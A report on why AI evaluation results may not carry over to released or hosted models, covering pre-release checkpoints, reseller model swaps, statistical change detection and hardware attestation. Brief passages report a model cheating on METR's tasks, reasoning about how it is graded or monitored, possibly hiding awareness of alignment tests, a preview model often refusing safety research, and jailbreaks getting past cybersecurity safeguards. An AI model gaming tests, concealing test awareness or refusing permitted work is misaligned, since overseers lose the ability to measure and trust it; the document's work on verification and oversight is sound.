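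METR's figures give an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose an early checkpoint fails 60 of 100 tasks, and 70% of those failures, or 42, are spurious. In METR's experience with earlier models, about half of such failures could be fixed with little effort. If an improvement such as better format-following turned 21 of them into passes, the score would rise from 40% to 61%, though the model would have learned nothing new about the work itself.

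If the released model is weaker than the tested one, a finding that the tested model was not dangerous can still be relied on. With o1, the released model was stronger. Roon defended testing an earlier version by saying that preparedness evaluations are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities, but that purpose makes it more important to test the stronger version.

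OpenAI rated o1 a low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and a medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those ratings may well have been right. Mowshowitz suspected that some of the low ratings should have been medium, but would have been surprised if any should have been high. But a description of the extra training is weak evidence that the earlier checkpoint's results apply to the later one. Running a sample of the agent tasks on both checkpoints would have been far more convincing.

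### Public results for a different o3 and a different Llama 4

The early version of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, scored much higher than the release version. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs benchmarks of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) announced record scores for o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. In April 2025, ARC Prize added a notice at the top that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was not the version tested. ARC Prize now calls the tested version o3-preview.

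The scores on the same 100 semi-private puzzles were far apart:

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

The released model returned no answer for seven puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, its score would have been only 60%. At high effort it answered 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first.

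ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences that could explain the drop. The released o3 was a different model, fine-tuned for chat and products, and accepted images as input. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. The preview had also used more computing power than the released product offered. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each difference contributed.

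The December scores were genuine results for the preview but a poor guide to the model customers could buy. Someone who saw only the name would have thought that o3 had lost a third or more of its ability in four months.

Meta's Llama 4 is a different case because the tested version was a special variant, not simply an earlier one. LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second there in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the Maverick model Meta had just released.

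In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons so that others could see what voters had seen, and it changed its rules. According to The Decoder (2025), the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, often with emoticons.

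Meta had some defence, since LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and the model's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. The label was correct, but it was of little use to readers who didn't know what it meant, because nothing explained that the result did not apply to the version they could download.

LMArena could quickly test the released model because Meta had published its weights. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that, once added to the leaderboard, this version ranked below rivals that were already months old. Outsiders could not compare the released version of o1 with its earlier checkpoint because OpenAI never offered that checkpoint to the public.

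### The final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR much better access in 2026. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published on June 26, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a second version that OpenAI calls "railfree". OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness. Such a guide would have been very useful for testing o1 in 2024.

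Neither organisation defines "railfree". The word could mean that OpenAI had switched off the filtering classifiers around the model, or that it had changed the model so it no longer refused dangerous requests. The second is more likely. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two ordinary pre-release checkpoints and a railfree one, and OpenAI disabled the biology filters for the whole assessment. If "railfree" had meant only that the filters were off, all three checkpoints would have been railfree. OpenAI also calls the railfree version a checkpoint, which suggests different weights.

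In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked how much access outside evaluators had received. It distinguished access to the ordinary model with its filters disabled from a higher level, access to a "helpful-only" or base model with no filters and no training to avoid harmful answers. It also listed permission to fine-tune the model. OpenAI has separately described giving a helpful-only model to a panel of outside experts. The railfree Sol was probably similar, though OpenAI may have made it differently.

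METR knew which version it had tested but still could not get a reliable measurement. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

Other evaluators of the same model worked with various versions, and OpenAI describes some of them only vaguely:

| Evaluator | What it tested | Version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
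|---|---|---|
| METR | Long software tasks | Final checkpoint and a railfree version |
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, all with biology filters off |
| UK AISI | Cyberattack skills | "Early access", no checkpoint named |
| UK AISI | Sabotage of safety research | No checkpoint named |
| Irregular, a security company | Finding and exploiting software flaws | No checkpoint named |
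| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Scheming and sabotage | No checkpoint named |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | Safeguards | A special endpoint that mirrored the product, with safeguards that changed during the test |

Several of these organisations may have tested the final weights. A reader can't tell, and the model's name is the same in every row.

UK AISI has been clearer in some of its own work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a technical report on whether models sabotage safety research, calls one of the models it tested "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" and describes it as a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. The evaluators found no confirmed sabotage, but the preview often refused to help with safety research. The separate name stops readers from assuming that the released Opus 4.5 refused just as often.

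METR described the version it tested as final, but it used the model through an API and had to take OpenAI's word for which weights it was testing. "Final" also referred to the summer release, and by August ChatGPT was using a newer version of Sol.

### When a capability result carries over

Whether a result from one checkpoint applies to another depends partly on what the result is. If an early checkpoint can do something dangerous, later versions probably can too, unless the developer deliberately removes the ability or shrinks the model. UK AISI found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 7 of 10 attempts. Whichever checkpoint AISI tested, a regulator could reasonably assume that the released weights could do the same.

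A failure is much weaker evidence. Irregular ran nine challenges at its "Elite" level, and Sol solved none. A model with a 28% chance of solving each one would fail all nine about 5% of the time. A better harness or further training might also turn some failures into successes.

To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator has to allow for all of these possibilities. A cautious way to do this is to add them up:

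S + E + T + U < L

S is the measured score, and L is the level at which the capability would cause concern. E is the amount that better elicitation, meaning getting the model to perform at its best, could add to the score. T is the amount that training after the test could add, and U is the margin for chance. E and T are hard to estimate, and the evaluator often has to do so from experience with earlier models.

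OpenAI's biology tests of Sol show why a score's distance from the threshold matters. The July version scored 7.6% on the protein-binding test, where OpenAI's threshold was 30%. Better elicitation, further training and chance would together have to add 22 points to change the conclusion, so it would probably hold for a different checkpoint. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, Sol scored 43.5% against a threshold of 54%. If the questions are a sample of the problems a user might have, the margin for chance on a test of that size is about 9 points, which leaves only about one point for better elicitation and further training. No decision depended on that result, because other tests had already led OpenAI to treat Sol as a high biological risk, but it would have been a poor result to carry over from an earlier checkpoint.

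Removing the safeguards makes E smaller, because most tests count a refusal as a failure even if the model knows the answer. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 83.8% when it counted them as right. For that set of prompts at least, the score without refusals must lie between the two. A version without safeguards would narrow the range by answering the questions.

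Testing without safeguards also gives a realistic picture of the ability a successful attacker would get. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that worked across many cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have lost almost none of the model's ability.

But a version without safeguards does not always perform best. SecureBio's highest scores came sometimes from the ordinary Sol and sometimes from the railfree version. OpenAI does not explain why. Chance could account for some of the difference, and removing refusals could have slightly damaged other abilities. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should therefore test both and use the higher score.

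Even the higher score is an upper bound only if the elicitation was good. OpenAI calls its own evaluations a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs, a different harness or fine-tuning could bring out more capability. In METR's 2024 tests, neither o1-preview nor o1-mini did better than the best public model. But METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", because small changes to the harness had produced large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

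Evaluators can allow for T by deciding in advance how much further training their conclusion should cover. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 also assessed the risks from incremental further development before release, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. A conclusion with some margin can still hold after a few more weeks of training, but it would not cover a larger change, such as a new round of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks.

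Once the release version exists, the developer can also measure T by running some of the same tasks on both checkpoints with the same harness. On a test like the 200-task example, ten runs of each checkpoint would usually reveal a difference of three points. The tasks should include those that the extra training was most likely to affect, which for o1 would have been tasks with many tool calls.

### Propensities and safeguards

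Some evaluations measure propensities, such as how often a model refuses, flatters, cheats or hides its mistakes. These propensities depend heavily on the last stages of training, which are the most likely to continue after an outside test. They can change quickly, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

At different points in Sol's training, OpenAI measured how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Metagaming became much less common on some sets of tests as training went on, while on others its rate barely changed. An evaluator with an early checkpoint could have got the right answer on one set and a badly outdated one on another, with no way to know which was which.

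A falling rate isn't always an improvement either, so a change between two checkpoints can be hard to interpret even when an evaluator has tested both. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed less often that it was being tested, or noticed just as often and mentioned it less. METR similarly worries that if a future model showed much less misbehaviour in general, training might have taught it to avoid detection.

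Removing safeguards doesn't help measure propensities the way it helps measure capabilities. A model that OpenAI has altered to stop refusing may also differ in how often it cheats or deceives, so a test of the railfree Sol could not set a limit on how often the ordinary Sol would. Measuring how the released model behaves requires testing the released weights with the system prompt and harness that people will use.

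Rerunning a test on a later checkpoint is less of a burden if the test is automatic. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used another model to grade the replies. To check the method, it applied the same procedure to GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real conversations. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so an estimate of 10 cases in 100,000 could easily mean a true rate of 7 or 15. The method is too imprecise to detect small changes, but a developer can quickly repeat it on the last checkpoint before release.

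Results about safeguards go out of date fastest, because the developer changes the safeguards in response to the test. The cybersecurity jailbreak that OpenAI found automatically succeeded 10% of the time against the initial safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened them, the rate fell to zero, though neither rate is much help in predicting how well a new attack would work.

UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds. In every round, it found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block all of these jailbreaks before launch, so they may no longer have worked on the released product. But UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Its results across several versions of the safeguards are a better guide to the released product than the success rate of any one attack.

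## Detecting a changed model from outside

An outsider who suspects that a hosted model has changed can send it the same prompts again and compare the answers. Checking whether the words are identical doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial hosts of two open models, always taking the most likely token, and ran the same models on their own machines. The hosts' answers never exactly matched the ones produced locally.

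The tester uses statistics to judge whether two sets of answers, one from a reference and one from the suspect endpoint, could have come from the same distribution. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the distributions were the same. The tester raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold, often 5%, which is also the false alarm rate. A test's power is its chance of raising an alarm when something has changed.

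For an open model, a tester can run the published weights and compare their outputs with the endpoint's. For a reseller, the tester can compare outputs with those from the developer's own API. For a closed model at its developer's endpoint, the only available comparison is usually with the same endpoint at an earlier date. That can reveal a change since monitoring began, but not whether the endpoint was serving the right model at the start.

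### Comparing whole answers

The method that asks least of an endpoint needs only ordinary text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. They do this for pairs of reference answers, pairs of endpoint answers, and pairs with one of each. If A is the average number of matches, the test statistic is, apart from scaling:

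D = A(reference, reference) + A(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × A(reference, endpoint)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long and, on average, two reference answers match at 20 positions, two endpoint answers at 24, and a mixed pair at 18. Then D = 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8.

To find out whether a D of 8 is large, the tester can shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and calculate D again. If only two of a thousand shuffles give a D of 8 or more, the p-value is 0.002. This is called a permutation test, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

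In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers per prompt. With a 5% false-alarm rate, their test had a median power (the chance of detecting a change) of 77.4% against models they had quantized or watermarked. The power depended heavily on the model. The test always detected 8-bit quantization in Llama-3 70B, one of Meta's open models, but detected it in Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, close to the false-alarm rate.

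The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. This worked even when the examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages, so a tester doesn't need to guess what a provider trained the model on.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies for four Llama models. They accepted either the full-precision weights or a 16-bit version as correct and used a stricter threshold of 1%. Eleven of the 31 endpoints still differed from Meta's weights, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

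The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication. Together AI had told customers that it quantized models, so passing the tests can't show that it was serving exactly the weights Meta released.

The statistic measures a distance, which roughly indicates how big a change is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But distance is only a rough guide to quality. On a programming test, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

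The test is weak when only some requests go to a different model. Cai and colleagues found that if a host sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy, the test did no better than chance. D is proportional to the square of the share, so at 20% it is only 0.2² = 4% of its value under complete substitution. In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, which would have reduced D to less than 3% of that value.

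Other methods that use only text have worse problems. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to tell different models' text apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues trained them to tell a model from its quantized copy, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because a quantized copy gives the same name and a system prompt can tell it to give another. Quantization also barely changes benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 88.4% on GSM8K at full precision and 87.5% in 8-bit form.

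### Auditing resellers

A reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, so some published results may describe a different model from the one named.

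The researchers tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a few carefully chosen prompts and finds the closest match among its reference models. At 11 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

Some of the mismatches look like fraud. One service's GPT-4o mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-5 at two services resembled a 9-billion-parameter model from the GLM family. Other mismatches are harder to explain as fraud, because a reseller has no obvious reason to give customers a more expensive model than they paid for. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like the full GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5 mini looked like GPT-5.

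When Zhang and colleagues tested the program on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, errors would explain about one mismatch among 24 endpoints, not 11, although the test covered only three honest endpoints. They acknowledge that a match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it, and that it doesn't show the seller's intent.

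An endpoint can also pass an identity check and still give bad answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Fingerprinting still found Gemini 2.5 Flash to be the closest match at all three, and model equality testing on AIME mathematics problems found no difference at any of them. A customer with medical questions would have learned more from the exam than from the fingerprint. The cause of the low scores is unknown. The shadow APIs may have used the right model with damaging settings, or a different model that the fingerprinting program mistook for it.

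*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler prompts, which ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong and peculiar preferences in these choices. Suppose a model asked for a number from 1 to 10 chose 7 in 600 of 1,000 reference answers, but a reseller's version chose it in only 20 of 50. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.005, so if the models were the same, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 200 audits.

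The full audit uses five such prompts, with 50 answers to each. It combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, because two models may agree on four prompts and differ sharply on the fifth. The tester must first collect 5,000 reference answers from a trusted endpoint, but can reuse them. For the four models whose costs Miao and colleagues report, the reference answers cost $0.06 to $0.96 and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048.

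The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, substituting one model for the other. For the same four models, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. It also works at a temperature of 1, the only setting the newest Claude models accept.

However, the audit often rejected the right model when only the settings had changed. If a reseller told DeepSeek's model to answer in lowercase or in the structured format JSON, the model failed at least 99% of audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as an added persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less affected, but some minor changes still made it fail up to 31% of audits. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference, but much weaker evidence that the reseller swapped the model.

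A reseller that swaps in a different model for only part of its traffic may be easier to catch this way than by comparing whole answers, provided the tester has reference answers from the likely substitutes. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated which model a reseller was mixing in and how often. With an even mixture and 50 answers per prompt, the typical error in the estimated share was about six percentage points. They assumed the reseller mixed models at a constant rate, and they haven't tried this on live services.

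### Prompts with tied tokens

Checking an endpoint every hour for a year takes thousands of audits, which is expensive even if each one is cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by finding prompts that are unusually sensitive to change. These prompts, called border inputs, are ones for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

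A tie is useful because a low temperature magnifies tiny differences. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to about 51%, which would take thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to more than 99%. If one token had started a full point ahead, the model at 0.01 would have chosen it almost every time both before and after the update, hiding the change.

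For two tokens, their formula for the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each answer simplifies to:

(signal / noise)² = p(1 − p)d² / T²

Here p is the probability of the first token, d is the change in the gap between the two tokens' scores, and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the signal grows without limit if the two tokens are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at 0.25. If one token clearly leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the signal falls to zero.

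Coarse rounding makes exact ties between tokens common, though in theory they should almost never happen. Small fluctuations on the server then decide which token the model outputs each time. To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that get more than one answer. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. They couldn't test two others because Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning and therefore its first token.

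After finding some border inputs, the tester sends each one 50 times to establish which tokens are tied, then sends it three more times at every later check. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. This rarely misses a broken tie, since the 50 reference answers will almost certainly include both tokens.

This rule often raises false alarms. If two tokens are still evenly tied, the chance that three answers all show the same one is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so a quarter of single-prompt checks would raise an alarm when nothing had changed. With five prompts, any one of which could set off the alarm, the rate would be 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%.

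The researchers therefore measured how far each prompt's new token proportions were from its old ones, and averaged these distances over the prompts. When two tokens are equally likely, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. The average over five prompts reaches 0.5 only if all five give three identical answers, which happens by chance once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, or about 1,200 checks, so even this rule could have produced about one false alarm. They also required the distance to stay low for at least four days and then high for at least four days. Four chance alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely if the days were independent.

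The researchers found eight changes. Together AI's changelog corroborates one of them, stating that the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29, 2026. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model a few days before the Mistral one, and the researchers suggest that the other hosts may have made a similar swap, though this is only a guess because they are different companies. The remaining five changes are unexplained.

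Together AI had published the Mistral redirection, but its customers still had reason to be surprised. The company says that when a new model has a large shift in behaviour or a meaningfully different benchmark profile, it does not redirect automatically and instead gives customers two weeks to switch themselves. It evidently considered Ministral an upgrade, and its list of redirects describes the two models as having the "same lineage". Chauvin and colleagues call the new model "entirely different", and its name suggests it has twice as many parameters. A broken tie doesn't show which description is right, because much smaller changes also break ties.

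### Tracking logprobs

An endpoint that returns logprobs gives a tester far more information per token, so a test needs very little text. In their earlier paper, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, depending on the provider.

The logprobs fluctuate from one request to the next because of batching and differences between machines, so the researchers compare averages. For each of the n tokens seen in either period, they calculate the mean logprob in the first period, a_i, and in the second, b_i. The test statistic is the average gap:

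S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Suppose three tokens have mean logprobs of −0.31, −1.52 and −3.20 in one period and −0.35, −1.40 and −3.28 in the next. The gaps are 0.04, 0.12 and 0.08, so their average, S, is 0.08. A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than ordinary fluctuation would produce. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the researchers give it the lowest logprob on that list, because its true value can't be higher.

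To compare methods, they built a benchmark called TinyChange from five small open models and 58 altered versions of each, made by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

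| Method | What the endpoint has to provide | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.670 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.878 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.9 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | $0.14 | 0.915 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The figures for border inputs come from the later study, which used nine models and a wider range of alterations, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The algebra questions did almost as well as logprob tracking, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but the questions cost more than 2,000 times as much. An earlier project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

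Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It had trouble detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less. Model equality testing performs poorly in the table partly because these changes are so small. It was designed to detect larger ones and, unlike logprob tracking, works where logprobs aren't available.

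### How often hosted models change

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Total monitoring, in endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
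| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights. A company that hosts an open model can alter its precision, software or chat template even when the weights stay the same, and these hosts seem to do so fairly often.

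The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a total of 6.9 endpoint-years. That is encouraging, but if large changes happened at random about once every two and a half years on each endpoint, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in that time. The result also applies only to OpenAI's own API. An endpoint for GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure showed a change between June and December 2025.

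The true number of changes could be higher or lower than 37. The researchers had no list of real changes to check against, so they set a very strict rule. They compared each day's logprobs with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would usually fall far below that. An update introduced gradually over two weeks might also never have caused a large enough change from one day to the next.

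A strict rule was sensible because testing an endpoint every hour with an ordinary 5% threshold would produce more than 400 false alarms a year. The 37 changes still include some double counting, because two of them appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The later border-input study found changes at almost three times the rate, about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but this estimate is based on only eight changes at a different set of endpoints. Both studies suggest that if a model on an open-model host was tested more than a year ago, there is a good chance its configuration has changed since.

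### Harmless alarms and missed changes

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why or whether it matters. New weights, a new system prompt or a new type of chip could set off the same alarm. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the most likely tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

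The researchers argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, because any such change could affect whether research can be repeated. That demand is fair, but detecting a change is a poor reason to throw out a test result, because a method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that leave every benchmark score the same. The researchers see logprob tracking as a cheap way to tell when to investigate further.

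Missed changes are more worrying. Methods that look only at the first token can miss changes that take effect later in the response, such as a provider shortening answers at busy times. A prompt like "x" also can't reveal a change that applies only to certain requests. For example, a monitor sending "x" every hour would never have triggered the safeguards that Anthropic briefly hid in Claude Fable 5, because they applied only to requests for help with building AI models. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, among its techniques, so the change might have been hard to detect even with the right prompts.

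All of these methods also monitor an API, so they can miss changes made only in a product, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update or Grok's faulty system prompts. To detect such changes, a tester would have to send prompts through the product and check for the behaviour that matters, as users did when they noticed GPT-4o's flattery.

### Withholding and evasion

Providers can make monitoring harder by returning less information. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned logprobs when Chauvin and colleagues requested them. Cai and colleagues reported that, in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. Providers can have a legitimate reason to withhold logprobs, since researchers have used them to work out secret details of a model's structure. But withholding them leaves outsiders with weaker methods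 for testing some of the most important models. The newest Claude models also can't be set to temperature zero, so testers have to compare ordinary sampled text.

A minimum answer length is much less of an obstacle. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the table, this minimum would raise the cost of logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

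A dishonest provider could also recognise monitoring queries and send them to the original model. Hourly queries containing only the letter "x" are easy to spot, and standard benchmark questions are just as recognisable. In the logprob study, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy, so a tester could make queries harder to recognise by using a new prompt for each comparison, as long as the reference data included it. Chauvin and colleagues add that being caught faking answers would damage a provider's reputation more than failing to announce an update.

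That may deter a large company from cheating over a routine update. It is less likely to deter an anonymous reseller, and most of the shadow APIs in the study by Zhang and colleagues had no identifiable owner. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably expose a determined provider. Outside monitoring is much better at catching changes that providers don't try to hide, which probably include most of the changes in these studies.

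## Proving which model gave an answer

A cooperating provider can supply much better evidence than an outsider can collect alone. It can record a model's identity at the time of a test and later show that the same model is answering users. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It says this would let an auditor check whether a running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

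The available methods require very different amounts of computing. Publishing a short code that identifies the weights takes almost none, while a mathematical proof can take dozens of times as much as generating the answer.

### Digests and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest, and publishing the digest doesn't reveal the weights.

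Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March. The developer computes the digest of the weights, and the evaluator publishes it with the results. In September, an inspector visits the data centre, computes the digest of the weights stored on a server and compares it with the published one. Cryptographers call the March digest a commitment, because the developer can't later produce different weights that match it.

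A match shows that the developer still has the file, but not that the file produced any particular answer. In March, the developer could have computed the digest of one model and connected the evaluator's API to another. In September, it could keep the right file on the inspected server and answer customers with a cheaper model on another server.

An honest developer's digests may not match even when nothing important has changed. The file that a server loads often differs from the one training produced. Developers may round the weights to fewer bits, rearrange them for a particular chip or split them among several chips, and each version has its own digest. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, so one snapshot could easily have three or more digests.

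The developer can solve this by giving the inspector the conversion program as well. The inspector runs it on the original file and checks that the output has the same digest as the file on the server. This works only if the conversion gives exactly the same result every time. Secure hardware can also do the conversion and sign a statement linking the two digests.

A provider can digitally sign each answer with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the answer and that nobody has altered it since. If Google signed Gemini's answers together with the model's name, the shadow APIs described earlier could not pass off another model's answers as Gemini's. But a provider that swaps its own models can sign the wrong name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the same party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

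### Attestation by hardware

With attestation, the verifier relies on a chip's signature instead of the provider's word. The general procedure, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes, can be extended to cover a model's weights:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key that nobody can extract, and vouches for the matching public key.
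2. The chip starts the provider's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area with encrypted memory that the machine's operating system can't read.
3. The chip computes a digest of the software as it loads. This digest is the "measurement".
4. The software loads the weights and computes their digest too.
5. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the digest of the weights and the random number, so the provider can't reuse an old report.
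6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the measurement against a list of approved software.

Someone also has to know what the approved software does. If the program fetched its system prompt from another computer after starting, for example, the measurement would not cover the prompt.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit system that works this way, described in *Attestable Audits*. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and a scoring program, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall result and a signed report containing the digests of the weights and the test. The report goes into a public log.

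When users later send prompts to the model, another TEE loads it only if its digest matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed report that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The auditor therefore knows that the digest belongs to the tested model, and the user knows that the same model gave the answer.

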